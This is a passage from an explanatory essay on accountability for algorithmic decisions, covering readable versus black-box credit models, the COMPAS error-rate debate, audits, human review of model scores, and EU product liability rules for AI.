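| Health surveys | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods* | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| Loan defaults | 0.716 | 0.783 |

The readable models in the first two rows can fit a curve to each factor. The one in the last row was a plain logistic regression, which gives each factor a fixed coefficient. Baesens and colleagues did not test the more flexible kind, so their result shows how much performance is lost by using the simplest readable model, and the best one may lose less. The gap shrank to 0.03 when they removed most of the defaults from the data.

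TabPFN-3 scored highest on the 14 sets of loan data, averaging 0.764, just ahead of CatBoost, a large collection of decision trees, at 0.750. TabPFN-3 is a deep network that its developers trained on other tables. It takes a lender's past loans as examples and needs no further training. It underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 sets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, but a lender could correct this in a separate step.

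Readable models have done well on loans too. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) matched a black box on Lending Club data with a readable model that used only a few of the available factors. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found that none was consistently best. A bank should therefore try several before concluding that it needs a network. Logistic regression remains the norm in regulated consumer lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), even though a 2015 benchmark found that combinations of models scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher.

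For a loan like Marta's, the case for a readable model is strong. The bank might lose some accuracy, which would mean more bad loans or more refusals of people who would have repaid. Rudin's weaker rule would at least require the bank to measure that loss before relying on a network.

### Where readable models run out

The argument is much weaker for language and images, where Baesens and colleagues call deep learning the uncontested leader. Rudin describes image networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A user can see which parts were matched, but a deep network still computes how similar they are. Rudin offers no comparable model for language.

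A bank could limit the problem by having a language model extract figures from Marta's documents and a readable model make the decision. Marta could then check the figures. This wouldn't work for tasks such as reading an X-ray, where nobody can reduce the relevant evidence to a short list of facts.

A readable rule can also be a bad one. The Florida rules openly treat young men differently from young women, and someone would still have to justify that. A readable model also doesn't guarantee that a refusal letter will help the applicant. Zhong and colleagues propose adding true but unnecessary conditions to explanations, so that competitors can't easily copy a lender's model. If the rule is to refuse anyone with an income below $5,000, the lender could tell a 19-year-old that it refused her because her income was below $5,000 and she was no older than 20. They count this as faithful because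 it contains the real rule, and they would add a notice that other reasons may exist. But she might wait until she was 21 to reapply and be refused again because her income was still below $5,000.

### Judging results instead of reasons

A regulator can measure how often a model is wrong, and about whom, without knowing why. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica did this for COMPAS by comparing the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County with their criminal records over the next two years.

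| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low-risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the errors were biased against Black defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied with figures like those in the third row, which show that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same for both groups. Both had their numbers right, and a formula shows how the numbers fit together:

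false alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of its higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and m is the share of its reoffenders who were not rated higher-risk. In the Florida data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If v and m are the same for two groups, the group with the higher p must have a higher rate of false alarms. A regulator therefore has to decide which kind of error matters most. It should also ask how far the records reflect policing, since they include only offences the authorities learned of.

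ProPublica also fitted a linear surrogate that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that a surrogate can depend on race even if the model it approximates uses only age and criminal history, because these are correlated with race. The objection undermines ProPublica's claim about what caused the scores, but the error rates in the table don't depend on that claim.

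Lenders are harder to audit this way, because no one can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. To estimate how often it refuses people wrongly, a bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept some losses.

Tests with matched applicants avoid this difficulty. An independent auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in postcode. Suppose the network treats both applicants the same in 920 pairs, approves only the one from the richer district in 70, and only the one from the poorer district in 10. The postcode changed the outcome in 80 pairs, mostly in favour of the richer district. The test would miss any discrimination through rent or length of residence, because these were the same within each pair. Error rates by group might reveal it, so an auditor should use both methods.

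Such audits put pressure on the bank and inform the public, but they don't settle an individual complaint. Suppose the network wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants in every group. It refuses 400 out of 10,000 such applicants, and an audit finds no disparity. Each of the 400 still has a valid complaint, but if Marta is one of them, she can't prove hers with the 4% figure.

### Making a person give the reasons

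The bank could instead have a loan officer decide, with the score as one input. The officer might write that Marta's debts are two-thirds of her income, that the bank's limit is half, and that her new job contract doesn't raise her income enough. A reviewer could check the figures against bank statements, the limit against the bank's policy, and the policy against repayment records. These reasons are a justification for the decision, so the reviewer can test them without explaining the network.

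They are worth little if the officer refuses everyone with a low score and then looks for a policy to justify the refusal. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people often approve a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. They may also follow it to limit their own responsibility.

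Some experiments support this worry. *BiasLab* (2026) reports one in which people with a racially biased AI adviser chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without an adviser chose equally across groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes another in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened racial disparities.

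Other people hardly follow the model. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. Several studies of real decisions found that people often overrode the algorithm's recommendations.

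Frequent overrides help only if people override the right cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. But *Man and machine* also reports that some judges did better than the algorithm. Researchers predicted those judges' decisions more accurately after adding facts from the case files, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, which suggests that the judges used these facts systematically.

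The most encouraging result comes from a field experiment in child protection, where staff decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. *Better Together?* (2025) found that staff who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, sex and income than staff who didn't. It also estimated that disparities would have been larger if the algorithm had decided alone.

Human review can therefore correct a model, but a bank can't assume its own reviewers do so. Reviewers probably need facts the model lacks and enough time to use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and give written reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. Training should include cases the model got wrong, and no reviewer's career should suffer because overrides take longer. The bank could also slip known errors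 into the officer's normal work and count how many she catches.

Even a careful officer's letter may not reveal how much the score influenced the decision, or whether Marta's postcode influenced the score.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Suppose a deep network controls Tomas's insulin pump. The pump gives him too much insulin, and he collapses and is injured. Nobody can say exactly why the network set that dose. Under ordinary rules of proof, that uncertainty could defeat his claim for compensation.

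The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, makes such claims easier. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless, but Tomas must still prove that the pump was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

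Two sets of rules help him do so. First, if he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as the pump's dose history and a hospital report, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present technical evidence in an easily understandable form.

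Second, the court must presume some of what he would otherwise have to prove:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The pump was defective |
| Tomas shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The pump was defective |
| Tomas shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The pump was defective |
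| The pump was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and Tomas shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for deep networks. According to the recitals in the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Tomas has to argue, but not prove, that proof is excessively difficult. He also doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Tests showing that the pump tends to overdose at readings like his might be enough to show that a defect is likely.

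Event logs have a new legal role under the rule in the second row, because a court should also presume that a product is defective if it can't keep logs the law requires. The AI Act's own logging duty doesn't apply to AI in products under EU safety legislation until August 2028.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, so Tomas has less to prove, but the burden of proof does not move entirely to the company. The company also escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. Makers of deep networks may well rely on this defence, but they will have to show that no one could have discovered the defect by testing, since their own ignorance is no excuse.

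Tomas could win his case without ever learning why the pump overdosed him. He would get compensation, and other manufacturers would have a reason to test their products and keep evidence.

### Why a refused loan isn't covered

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. A purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination does not by itself create liability. So Marta can't use the directive to claim for a refused loan, even if she can show that her postcode caused the refusal. She may still have a right to compensation under other laws, such as the GDPR.

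A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to her. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to claim compensation when someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It could have helped people who suffered discrimination, if their national law allowed compensation. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mainly governs how companies build and use systems, and it gives Marta no general right to compensation.

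Another gap concerns which company should pay. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies that build and use a system. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. The EU's Product Liability Directive partly prevents this by barring manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

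### Which approach helps whom?

| | Marta, refused a loan | The bank's regulator | Tomas, injured by a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | She can see the rule and contest it or try to meet it | Can check the rule for forbidden factors | He could find a faulty rule, if a readable model can do the job |
| Outcome tests | They may support a discrimination claim but can't show that her refusal was wrong | Can find patterns that no single complaint would reveal | They may show that a defect is likely |
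| Human reasons | She can challenge the figures and the policy | Can inspect files and override rates | Little help if the pump acts without review |
| Product liability rules | No help with a refused loan | Not a tool for supervising lenders | He can win without explaining the network |

Marta would gain most from a readable model, since she could use its rule to contest the refusal and to plan another application. If the bank keeps its network, she needs an officer's written grounds and some way to test the network herself, such as Stewart's proposed right to query it. The regulator should start with outcome tests, because it can run them whichever model the bank uses. Tomas should start with a request for disclosure, because the manufacturer must either hand over evidence he can use or face a presumption that its pump was defective.
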